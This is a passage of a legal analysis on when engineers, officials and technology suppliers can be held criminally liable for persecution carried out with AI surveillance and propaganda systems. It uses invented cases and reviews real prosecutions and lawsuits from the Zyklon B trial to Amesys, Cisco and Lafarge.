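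### When nobody typed in an ethnicity

Beyond the default mental element, persecution requires that the accused targeted people because of their group. In 2002, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Milorad Krnojelac, the warden of a prison at Foča in eastern Bosnia, that the accused must consciously intend to discriminate, and that knowing one's conduct has a discriminatory effect is not enough.

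Case A raises little doubt on this point, because the ministry scores only the minority. In a variant of the case, the platform scores all 20 million people in the country, of whom 2 million belong to the minority, and its records contain no field for ethnicity or religion. It flags 20,000 people, 18,000 of them from the minority. It therefore flags 0.9 per cent of the minority and about 0.011 per cent of everyone else, which makes a member of the minority 81 times as likely to be flagged.

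Whether anyone intended this depends on how it came about. An official may have told the engineer to give weight to visits to certain buildings because that was how to find "them". In that case the official chose the proxy because it identifies the group, and the missing field is no defence. If anything, it suggests that he had something to hide. Alternatively, the engineer may have trained the model on ten years of arrest records from police who had always arrested more of the minority. The model could then reproduce the pattern without anyone choosing it. A human rights court could still call the result discrimination, but until somebody looks at the figures, nobody has the intent that persecution requires.

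The difficult case is an official who sees the model's effect on the minority and keeps using it. If an analyst reports the figure of 18,000 to the minister in May, and the minister replies that the model is accurate, he can say under the *Krnojelac* test that he knew of the effect and regretted it. The prosecutor's best answer is to look at what officials did after the model had flagged people. If the police detained 11,800 of the 18,000 flagged members of the minority and only 200 of the other 2,000, the model cannot explain the difference, because it flagged all of them. It would also help to show that the engineer had offered a version that found as many genuine suspects while flagging far fewer members of the minority, and that the ministry refused to try it.

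There is a precedent for inferring discrimination from numbers. Guards and officials from the Omarska camp in north-western Bosnia argued that the camp held security suspects. In the 2005 *Kvočka* appeal, the judges answered that nearly all the detainees were non-Serbs, and that a court could reasonably conclude they were held for that reason. A model that mostly flags members of one group is weaker evidence, because Omarska operated during an openly ethnic campaign, and poverty or past policing can also skew a model's flags.

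In Krnojelac's 2003 appeal, the judges held that someone who helps with persecution must know that the perpetrators intend to discriminate but need not share that intent. The engineer and the supplier can therefore be guilty without being hostile to the minority.

### The engineer who sees one component

For a crime against humanity, the accused must also know of the attack, though under the Elements of Crimes he does not have to know all its characteristics or the details of the state's policy. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard in the 2002 appeal of Dragoljub Kunarac, a Bosnian Serb soldier, accepting that it was enough if the accused took the risk that his acts were part of an attack. That is hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute, which requires "knowledge of the attack", so the ICC would probably insist on knowledge.

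An engineer who works on one part of a system may not know how his work is used, or may not know the scale of the abuse it supports. He may know from the news that the police are rounding up the minority, but believe that the score he works on decides who gets extra checks at airports. He then does not know that he is helping the police. Or he may know that the police receive his score, but not that they are detaining thousands of people. He may then know that he is helping with a few bad arrests, but not that he is helping with a crime against humanity.

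Judges infer such knowledge from the circumstances. The *Blaškić* trial judges looked at the accused's position, the scale and seriousness of the crimes, and how widely people knew of them. An attack on a whole population is hard to hide from people in the same country, though a secret prison may be easy to hide.

An engineer may also learn from the work itself what the system is for. If the ministry retrains the scoring model every month on which flagged people the police detained, the engineer who maintains the model handles a dated list of the detentions. Splitting the work into small tasks protects the people who build login pages, but it is much less likely to protect that engineer.

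An engineer who finished the model a year before the first arrest is in a different position. Under the Elements of Crimes, when an attack is only just beginning, the mental element is met if the perpetrator intended to further it. A prosecutor would need evidence that the engineer had this intention or kept working after the arrests began.

### What a helper must want

Under Article 25(3)(c), a person who aids a crime is liable only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The wording resembles that of the American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, and lawyers disagree about how strict the requirement is.

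On the narrowest reading, the helper must want the crime to happen. A supplier who would be just as happy for the ministry to use his cameras to monitor traffic does not want the crime, so hardly any commercial seller would be guilty.

The trial judges in the 2016 case about bribed witnesses took a middle position. They held that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence, and that merely knowing his help will assist is not enough. But he need not aim for the offence itself to happen, as long as he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A supplier can then be indifferent to whether anyone goes to prison and still be guilty, if he meant to make the detentions easier. Suppose the ministry complains that alerts reach patrols too slowly, and he has his staff rewrite them so that they arrive within a minute. He means to speed up the arrests, even if he does it only to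 keep a customer.

Other lawyers, including the law professor James Stewart, read the phrase more broadly. They apply "purpose" to the act of helping and Article 30 to its consequences, so a supplier who is virtually certain that his software will aid the detentions meets the requirement. This reading fits the Statute's definition of intent, but it makes the word "purpose" almost redundant and is hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment. The middle position is the safest guide to what the ICC would do.

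Under that position, most technology executives could not be held liable. Wilmshurst and colleagues (Chatham House, 2026) consider the head of a social media company whose algorithms amplify hateful posts, and conclude that the amplification might count as assistance but that the executive will often lack the necessary purpose. They see a stronger case where an authoritarian leader promotes home-grown platforms to carry out criminal policies. They also contrast the Statute with United Kingdom law, under which a helper must intend to assist but can be indifferent to whether anyone commits the crime.

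Article 25(3)(d) also allows prosecution for contributing to a group's crime. The contribution must be intentional, and the person must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". Under the second alternative, it does not matter whether the supplier acted for money, which makes this the most useful provision in the Statute for charging suppliers. The prosecutor must still prove that the supplier knew what the group intended, and a general suspicion that the government is brutal is not enough. In Katanga's case, the judges relied partly on his knowledge of the fighters' hatred of the Hema, the ethnic group they attacked, and of an earlier massacre at Nyankunde. Evidence that a supplier knew how a ministry had used the last system it bought could play the same role.

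Customary law, which national courts may apply, makes knowledge the mental standard for all aiding and abetting. In *Tadić*, the first case the Yugoslavia tribunal tried, the appeals judges required awareness of the essential elements of the crime. In *Blaškić* they added that the helper need not know exactly which crime will be committed, as long as he knows that one of several probably will be and one of them is. This requires much less than virtual certainty. The judges in the appeals of Charles Taylor and Nikola Šainović, who rejected specific direction, also applied the knowledge standard, as has France's highest court in a case against a company.

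Coco raises much the same question with his own surveillance scenario, in which an intelligence officer knew that the system was biased and open to misuse, justified it on security grounds, and did not aim to help anyone commit persecution. Coco writes that the officer's guilt would depend on whether the applicable law requires purpose. He may be slightly too optimistic about a conviction where knowledge is enough. Even under customary law, the prosecutor would have to prove the officer knew that someone would probably misuse the system, not just that someone could.

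### The supplier at three dates

The dates and numbers below are invented, and they show how the same man's position changes while his product stays the same.

On 1 March the supplier's staff check that flags are passing correctly through the database. They take a random sample of 500 flagged people and find that 200 meet none of the ministry's written security criteria. This suggests that about 40% of the 20,000 flags, or around 8,000, have no security basis, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The manager receives the report and initials it.

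On 10 June a foreign newspaper reports that the police have detained 5,000 members of the minority without charge, and prints part of a leaked list. The manager sends the article to his chief technician and asks, "Is this us?" The technician replies the next morning that the reference numbers on the list come from their database.

The police detain another 3,000 people between the article and 1 September, when the manager renews the maintenance contract for a year. They detain 4,000 more after the renewal.

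| Standard | 1 March: the test | 10–11 June: the article and the reply | 1 September: the renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, narrow reading | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable unless he wanted the detentions |
| Purpose, as the 2016 ICC judges read it | Not provable | Not provable | Provable if the renewal included work meant to speed up the detentions |
| Knowledge of the group's intention, Article 25(3)(d) | Not provable | Arguable | Probably provable |
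| Knowledge in customary law | Not provable unless he knew what the police did with flags | Probably provable | Provable |
| Recklessness, as a proposed standard | Arguable | Provable | Provable |
| Negligence, as a proposed standard | Probably provable | Provable | Provable |

The test result contains no information about detention, so it proves little at the time. But because the ministry scores only the minority, a manager who knows that 4 flags in 10 have no security basis has good reason to think that people are being flagged for their group membership. When he learns in June that flags lead to detention, his knowledge of both facts becomes strong evidence that he knew of the ministry's discriminatory intent.

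He must have this knowledge when he gives the help. What he read in June does not make selling the software before March a crime. The prosecutor would therefore charge the maintenance from 11 June and the renewal, and link them to the 7,000 later detentions. The charges could include the first 5,000 only if the platform also helped to keep those people locked up, for example by managing their records or blocking their release.

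The defence would argue that newspapers make mistakes and that the ministry denied the story. That argument is reasonable for a few days in June, and perhaps for longer if he switched off the feed to the police while he waited for an answer. It is weak by September, because his own technician had confirmed the source of the list. A letter from the ministry promising to respect human rights would add little, since it would come from the people the newspaper had accused.

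### Choosing not to know

In a variation of this case, the manager sees the headline on 10 June but does not open the article. He tells his staff to keep the subject out of their emails and cancels a second test planned for July. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it.

Many national courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English judges have long said that a person who shuts his eyes to the obvious knows it.

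Article 30 does not say that deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge. The closest provision in the Statute is Article 28, under which a civilian superior can be guilty if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" his subordinates' crimes. A defence lawyer would argue that the drafters knew how to write such a rule and left it out of Article 30. The prosecutor would answer that the definition of knowledge does not need to be extended, since a man who cancels a test because he knows what it will show is already aware of the result.

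The ICC has not settled the point, and a sensible court would ask how sure the manager was. If he had seen the March figures and the headline, and his own police contacts had joked about "your arrests", he was aware in the ordinary sense. He was not aware if he avoided the news only because he disliked reading about politics. The prosecutor's task is easier under customary law, where awareness that crimes will probably happen is enough, because a manager who took trouble to avoid the news probably thought the crimes were likely.

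Scharf and Bazzy worry that fault-based rules encourage developers to learn as little as possible about their own systems, and argue that accessory liability removes this incentive. It removes only part of it, because existing accessory rules also depend on knowledge. Ignorance therefore still protects developers unless judges count deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In practice it may protect them less than people expect, because an instruction to stop testing can be evidence that the ignorance was deliberate.

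### Words and results that nobody planned

In Case B, a language model writes the messages, and the operator may never read them. Suppose he asks for a million posts that will make readers afraid of the minority, and 1,000 of them contain calls to kill. If he had no reason to expect those calls, he did not intend them.

Then complaints arrive with screenshots, and he orders another million posts with the same instructions. Each post has only about a one in a thousand chance of calling for murder, but the chance that none of the million does is practically zero. He can therefore be virtually certain that the batch will include calls for murder, so scale could turn a small error rate into the near certainty that Article 30 requires.

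The defence has a serious argument that a company digging a long tunnel may be nearly sure that some worker will die, yet nobody says that it kills him intentionally. But the tunnel company tries to prevent the death, while the operator could have filtered out the calls to kill and chose not to. ICC judges have not had to decide whether that difference affects intent or only blame. Even if the operator knew that the batch called for killings, he would not be guilty of inciting genocide unless he also aimed to destroy the group. The likelier charges are persecution and, if he was also virtually certain that killings would follow, instigation.

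ICCBA's *Position Paper* (2025) asked the ICC prosecutor to explain what "the ordinary course of events" means when an AI system works as designed or trained but its outputs are not fully predictable. The NUS Centre for International Law reports that the legal scholar Christine Carpenter also found the draft cyber policy unclear about the mental element in crimes involving AI.

Part of the answer is that a person can know or intend the kind of output without predicting the exact output. A gunner who shells a town intends to hit houses, even though he does not know which house each shell will hit. Someone who trains a model on propaganda from a massacre cannot predict its exact sentences, but he knows what sort of sentences it will produce. The same reasoning answers much of the concern about black boxes in Case A. Coco describes a disagreement over whether users must understand how a system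 works or only what effects to expect where they use it. The second view is surely right for surveillance. The operator needs to know that the police detain the people on his list, and he can know that without understanding how the model weighs a phone call.

Some harm really is unforeseen. Chatham House gives the example of an operator who must quickly approve a list of networks that an AI program has identified as military, and who cannot check how it reached its conclusions. If one of the networks proves to be civilian, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of attacking civilian objects. Chatham House also cites NotPetya, destructive software apparently meant for Ukrainian targets, which spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries.

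Officials who run a surveillance system soon learn of such unexpected results. Suppose the ministry trains its model in the capital, where few people phone abroad, then uses it in a border province where nearly every family has relatives across the frontier. It flags 9,000 people in a week. An official who did not foresee this has made a mistake of fact, which excuses him under Article 32 if it means that he lacked intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was careless. Once he has seen the totals a month later, he is no longer mistaken. Some lawyers would say he should have known from the start, because models often fail in places unlike those in their training data, but an ICC prosecutor would have to show that he did know.

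### What proves a state of mind

Defendants rarely admit their purpose, so judges infer it from the evidence, and they can convict only if no other reasonable conclusion fits. Chatham House notes that digital work can obscure the link between a person and a distant harm, but it can also leave a retrievable record of what each person did.

Emails and chat messages show what someone heard and when, while design choices show what they wanted the system to do. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was built for particular industrial control systems, so its makers could hardly claim that they had intended something else. In Case A, the comparable evidence might be that the engineer lowered a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 the day after the police reported 6,000 empty beds. A list exempting party officials from scoring would suggest that the ministry knew the scores were not a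 neutral measure of danger. In Case B, the ministry's instructions to the model would be similar evidence.

Test logs are limited evidence of what an engineer knew. They may prove that an account opened a report, but not that its owner read the relevant part, or that the owner was the person who opened it, since colleagues sometimes share passwords. A sarcastic comment in the code may be only a joke. The model's later explanation of why it flagged someone is not evidence of what the engineer was thinking.

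An employee's written objections can count for or against him. Suppose the engineer warns his superiors three times that the police are using the score for mass arrests, and then goes back to work. His warnings help him under a purpose test, because they suggest that he did not want to assist, but under a knowledge test they are close to a confession. A colleague who understood just as much and kept quiet would be harder to convict under that test. Prosecutors can correct for this when they choose whom to charge, and judges can reduce the sentence, but under customary law an objection protects employees only if they also stop helping.

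### Whether to lower the standard

Several scholars think these requirements let too many people escape liability. They have mostly written about autonomous weapons, which may kill civilians even though nobody wanted them to.

Recklessness has the strongest legal precedent. Under the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, a person attacks them "wilfully" if he accepts the possibility of doing so. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this interpretation when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In Case A, a recklessness standard might apply to the supplier as early as March, if he knew that the police acted on flags. It might also apply to the power company and the phone network, whose managers know just as well what sort of government they serve. The usual definition covers only unjustified risks, which would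 probably exclude them, but judges would then have to decide which exports to a repressive state are worth the risk.

A negligence standard would cover people who failed to notice a risk at all. Coco says that lowering the threshold this far could ensure accountability for people who design or deploy AI without enough care, though he notes that weapon manufacturers typically owe no duty of care to the victims. International law already uses negligence in some rules. A recruiter of child soldiers is guilty if he should have known that a child was under 15, and a military commander if he should have known of his troops' crimes. Both rules apply to someone who has deliberately taken on recruits or command and is careless about one further fact, so neither supports convicting a programmer of persecution because he should have asked more questions.

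Strict liability would require no guilty state of mind. Coco reports Carpenter's suggestion that it might apply to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, judged by the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could remove it, and how unusual the activity is. Scharf and Bazzy recount that Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake would impose strict liability through the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, in which members of a criminal plan are liable for foreseeable crimes outside it.

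That doctrine began with the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who took part in a campaign to drive non-Serbs out of the Prijedor region. Five men died in the village of Jaskići during one operation. In 1999 the appeals judges convicted him of the killings, although nobody had proved that he fired a shot or that the plan included murder. In Case A, the doctrine could make the operator responsible if guards beat detainees to death, or if the platform began flagging a second minority and the police detained its members too.

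Scharf and Bazzy object that the extended form still requires fault and had weak foundations before *Tadić*. They are right on both points, but they describe the fault as negligence, whereas the *Tadić* judges required that the accused willingly took the risk, which is closer to recklessness. The doctrine also would not help if a machine did everything because, as Coco points out, there would then be no crime. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in 2016, holding that foresight of a companion's crime is evidence of intent but not a substitute for it.

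The main objection to all these proposals is that criminal law should punish people only for their own guilt. Chatham House argues that the gravity of the label "international crime" counts against convicting people without fault. This objection is decisive against strict liability, under which a person could be labelled a persecutor even after taking every precaution. Strict liability also could not deter him, since there would be nothing he should have done differently. The objection is weaker against recklessness, because a person who knowingly takes unjustified risks with other people's liberty is guilty of something serious.

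Case A gives these reforms little support. The minister and the police chiefs meant to detain 12,000 people, and Article 30 covers them as it stands. Suppliers who knew what was happening and did not care might wrongly escape liability, because Article 25(3)(c) requires "purpose". Replacing that requirement with knowledge would bring the ICC into line with customary law and still leave careless programmers to regulators and civil courts.

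## Court cases against technology suppliers

National courts have tried suppliers since 1946, so the manager in Case A would not be the first businessman to face such a charge. Courts have convicted people who sold chemicals and a company that paid armed groups. Sales of surveillance equipment have led to charges and lawsuits, but no court is known to have convicted a supplier of complicity in the torture or persecution that followed.

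### The Zyklon B trial

The SS murdered people at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, a pesticide based on prussic acid. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed Zyklon B, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution accused them of committing a war crime by supplying gas that they knew would be used to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps.

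The judge advocate, the lawyer advising the panel, told the officers they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew the gas was for killing people. The officers did not have to find that Tesch wanted anyone to be killed.

The main dispute was over what the defendants knew. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in the firm's files, in which Tesch described talking to army officers about killing Jews with prussic acid instead of shooting them. The evidence against Weinbacher was less direct. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, and he had access to its records. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them in May 1946.

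The officers acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised them that if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz, no amount of knowledge would make him guilty. The officers gave no reasons for any of the verdicts, which limits the trial's value as a precedent.

Two years later, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben over the same gas. The directors had sat on the supervisory board of another firm that sold it. The judges accepted that large shipments had gone to the camps, but reasoned that crowded camps also needed a lot of it as insecticide, so knowing about the shipments did not prove knowledge of the murders. Sellers of databases and cameras can likewise argue today that their products have lawful uses, so knowing about a sale does not prove knowledge of a crime.

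That argument failed for Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Dutch judges found that he knew what Iraq would make with it and convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds. After two appeals, his sentence was 16 and a half years.

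### Interception equipment for Libya and Egypt

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell equipment for intercepting and analysing communications to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In October 2011, as the regime collapsed, two human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in Paris for complicity in torture. The prosecutor's office saw insufficient grounds for an investigation, but an investigating judge opened one in May 2012, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. French procedure lets victims' groups take such complaints to a judge.

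*Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, by FIDH, one of the two groups, reports that Libyan victims told the judges the security services had identified them through surveillance before arresting and torturing them. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light in 2016 and reportedly showed that the regime had used the Amesys equipment extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents.

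This evidence concerns what the Libyans did. A court would also have to find that managers in France knew about it, and the best evidence of their knowledge may be whom they dealt with. According to French press reports, their contacts included Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. In 1999 a Paris court had convicted him in his absence over the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people. Anyone selling him interception equipment had reason to expect that he would use it for serious abuses, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the managers knew about torture.

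Amesys admits the contract but says its equipment could not monitor telephone lines, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. The complaint is about internet communications, so this defence does not address it.

In 2021 the judges charged the company, two executives and two employees. The Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives in November 2022 but set aside those against the employees. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) reports that the investigation is now complete. The decision whether to hold a trial is still pending, more than 14 years after the complaint.

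The Egyptian case ended sooner. FIDH complained in 2017 that Nexa Technologies, which it regards as Amesys under a new name, had sold surveillance equipment to Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government in 2014. Judges charged Nexa and four executives in 2021 with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. A Paris court dropped the charges in December 2022, according to Middle East Monitor's *Charges dropped against French company that sold spyware to Egypt* (2022).

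The fullest public explanation comes from the company, an interested party. Nexa Technologies (2024) said it had sold a tool for extracting metadata, such as which internet address connects to which server, and that the tool gave no access to content or precise locations. It added that French export control had not refused the sale.

A record of who connected to a banned website is enough to lead to an arrest, so the metadata argument is weaker than it sounds. The export argument is stronger. Permission to export equipment is not permission to assist torture, but if the officials who reviewed the sale saw no reason to stop it, a prosecutor will find it harder to show that the managers knew it would lead to torture.

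Nexa also denied having anything to do with the Libyan sale, and said that another French group, Atos, owned the company responsible.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, some members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued the American network equipment maker Cisco and two of its executives in California. *Doe v. Cisco* was a civil case in which the victims sought compensation.

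The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had designed much of the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that let the police identify Falun Gong members from their internet activity. They said that Cisco later added video surveillance with facial recognition and that engineers in San Jose kept improving the system. They also alleged that officials used information from the system, including details about relatives, to pressure detainees into renouncing their beliefs under torture.

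If true, the plaintiffs' allegations are unusually direct evidence of Cisco's knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarises them in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows allegedly promoted its products as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. Internal files allegedly called the movement's members "viruses" and contained a pledge to meet the programme's repressive aims. Cisco has long denied customising its products for repression.

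No court ever tested these allegations. A district judge dismissed the suit in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2023. It held that international law clearly recognises liability for aiding and abetting and that knowledge is enough to establish it. Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide three questions, including whether knowledge or purpose was the right test, but the Court's January 2026 order took up only the other two.

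On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the case. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. By six votes to three, the justices held that the statute does not allow courts to create new rights to sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should do so, because such suits affect foreign policy. A separate law lets victims sue torturers, but eight of the nine justices agreed that it does not cover people who assist torturers.

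In her dissent, Sotomayor pointed out that Congress and the State Department had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, so a suit against an American company was unlikely to harm relations much further. She also noted that Cisco had not disputed that aiding and abetting is an offence under international law. The majority did not disagree on that point. It ruled only that the suit could not proceed in American courts, and suggested that the political branches or "other international actors" might provide redress.

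The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the decision leaves no effective way to examine such claims under federal law. That is nearly right for compensation claims by foreign victims. American export controls and sanctions still apply to the companies, but they protect foreign policy interests, and victims cannot use them to get a hearing.

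### Lafarge and the meaning of complicity

The most important modern rulings on corporate complicity in crimes against humanity concern the French cement company Lafarge, which kept its plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria running until September 2014. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 but left its Syrian employees in place. To keep the plant open, it paid almost €5.6 million to Islamic State (ISIS), the local al-Qaeda affiliate and intermediaries. It paid more than €800,000 for safe passage and €1.6 million for raw materials from quarries under ISIS control, as The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* reports.

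In 2018 French judges charged Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity. The Paris appeal court struck out that charge in November 2019, reasoning that the payments had an economic purpose and were not made in order to take part in the crimes, according to TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*. If that reasoning had survived, almost no commercial supplier could be an accomplice in France, since almost every supplier acts for money.

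On 7 September 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned the decision. It held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not belong to the criminal organisation, share its plan or approve of the crimes. It is enough to know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit such crimes, and to aid or assist them. The judges added that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, although their combined acts make such crimes possible.

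In 1997 the same court had already held that Maurice Papon, a wartime official in Bordeaux who helped organise the deportation of Jews, could be an accomplice without sharing the Nazis' ideology. The 2021 decision applied this principle to a company whose motive was profit.

The judges said that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose was enough for complicity. That passage will be harder to use against technology firms, because a police ministry, unlike ISIS, also does lawful work such as directing traffic and investigating burglaries. In a case about a government, prosecutors could rely on the general rule but would still have to show how the firm's help was connected to the crimes.

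In January 2024, France's Court of Cassation upheld the charge against Lafarge of complicity in crimes against humanity, but dropped a charge of endangering employees. The court was deciding whether the charges could go ahead. JURIST's *France top court upholds charges of crimes against humanity against manufacturing company* (2024) quotes a description of Lafarge as the first company in the world to be charged with crimes against humanity. IFHV's *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law* (2026), a legal analysis from a German institute, confirms that the complicity proceedings were still pending in June 2026.

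On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and four former executives on separate charges of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. It fined the company €1.125 million, about a fifth of what it had paid out in Syria. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, was sentenced to six years in prison and said he would appeal. Christian Herrault, who according to the judgment led the negotiations with ISIS, was sentenced to five years. Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* notes that the verdict is not final. Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and paid $778 million.

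Terrorist financing is easier to prove than complicity, because the prosecution only has to show that money knowingly went to a terrorist group, without connecting it to any particular massacre. However, *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria*, by ECCHR, one of the groups behind the original complaint, reports that the former Syrian employees received no compensation because the judges held that individuals cannot be victims of terrorist financing. There is no equivalent offence of equipping a persecutor. The closest offences are breaches of sanctions or export rules, which would apply only if a government had already restricted the sale.

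### Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories

No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a camera or cloud company over surveillance in Xinjiang or surveillance of Palestinians. The closest proceedings concern other industries. A French investigation into Uyghur forced labour examined whether several multinational clothing companies had concealed crimes against humanity, an offence that can cover profiting from a crime under French law. The case was dismissed with nobody charged, according to TRIAL International's 2026 review.

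The Dutch case against Riwal, a crane rental company, went a little further. Its cranes had helped build Israel's separation barrier in the West Bank. After a complaint from the Palestinian group Al-Haq, Dutch police searched the company's offices in 2010. The prosecutor closed the case in 2013, partly because the company's contribution was small and it had taken steps to end the work. A cloud firm that stopped serving a military unit after a complaint would probably ask prosecutors to close its case for similar reasons.

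### People and companies

Whether a company can face a criminal trial depends on the country. Under French law a company is criminally liable for offences that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf. Dutch courts can also convict companies, but German courts can only impose administrative fines on them. In 1998 the drafters of the Rome Statute considered a French proposal to give the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over companies, but dropped it, largely because many legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the only international court to have convicted a company, fined a newspaper publisher €6,000 for contempt in 2016.

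| Case | Kind | People | Company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B | Criminal | Two convicted, one acquitted | Not charged | Final |
| Van Anraat | Criminal | Convicted | Not charged | Final |
| Amesys | Criminal | Two executives charged | Charged | Investigation complete, no verdict |
| Nexa | Criminal | Charges dropped | Charges dropped | Company has ceased trading |
| Cisco | Civil | Two executives sued | Sued | Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs |
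| Lafarge, terrorist financing | Criminal | Four former executives convicted | Convicted | Verdict not final |
| Lafarge, crimes against humanity | Criminal | Rulings concerned only the company | Charged | Still under investigation in mid-2026 |

Charging a company has practical advantages, because a company can pay a fine after its managers have retired and investigators can search its offices. But a company can change hands or close. Holcim, the Swiss group that bought Lafarge in 2015, says it knew nothing about the dealings in Syria. A prison sentence, such as the one Herrault began on the day of the verdict, stays with the convicted manager even if the company is sold.

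Individual knowledge also matters when the company is the defendant, because a French court has to find that a manager or representative committed the offence for the company's benefit. If 40 employees each knew only part of the facts and none of the managers knew enough, the company is as hard to convict as the individuals.

General support for a government can be too little to sustain charges, even when the accused held high office. In 2022 French judges charged Adib Mayaleh, a French-Syrian former head of Syria's central bank, with complicity in the regime's crimes. They cancelled the charges in 2024 for lack of evidence, leaving him as an "assisted witness", a status between witness and suspect. In October 2025 French prosecutors asked for Pierre Kayondo, a former shareholder in RTLM, to be tried for genocide and complicity in genocide. He is also suspected of joining in massacres, so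 a conviction might not show whether funding propaganda is enough on its own.

Civil suits require less proof than criminal trials, and the victims decide whether to bring them. Companies sometimes settle, as Yahoo did in 2007 with the families of two Chinese dissidents who were imprisoned after its Chinese business gave the police information about their accounts. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* removes most of the pressure on companies to settle such suits.

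Other civil claims remain possible. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, under American computer-hacking law, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The case concerned the intrusion into WhatsApp's platform, and the journalists and activists whose phones NSO's customers had attacked were not parties to it.

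### What terms of use prove

Most large technology firms publish rules on what their customers may do. Two recent disputes show how a court might treat those rules as evidence.

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets. The Israeli military replied that its contracts were lawful and that Microsoft did not store or process data for it.

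Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. In September, after a second review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because the company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It kept other contracts with Israel, including for cybersecurity.

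Smith said that Microsoft had respected the customer's privacy and not looked at its data. The reviewers had instead used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. This matters for suppliers who plead ignorance, because even a cloud provider that cannot read what its customers store may have enough information in its own files to work out what they are doing.

If Microsoft's managers were later charged, cutting off the service would be good evidence that they did not want to assist. It would not establish what anyone knew before August 2025. A prosecutor would look at what the Microsoft engineers in contact with the unit had been told, and whether they passed it on. No court has made findings about any of this.

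In its dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic had insisted in advance that nobody use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans. Bechrakis recounts that the department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with AI, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

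Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments are more accountable than companies, and a military cannot easily plan around a supplier's veto. But "lawful" usually means lawful under the customer's own rules, and a persecuting government writes those rules itself. If the supplier in Case A had sold his software for all lawful uses, the clause would not have excluded any detention that the ministry had legalised.

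In March 2026, a federal judge blocked the department's "supply chain risk" label. She ruled on how the government had treated a contractor and did not decide whether any surveillance was criminal. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so by itself it would not have prevented a customer from using the model to watch a minority abroad.

Terms of use on their own are weak evidence for a supplier's defence. They show that the supplier foresaw a type of misuse, which can hurt its case if it ignored signs of that misuse. Enforcing them is much better evidence. A firm that has cut off three customers for surveillance can credibly say that it would have cut off a fourth if it had known about the misuse.

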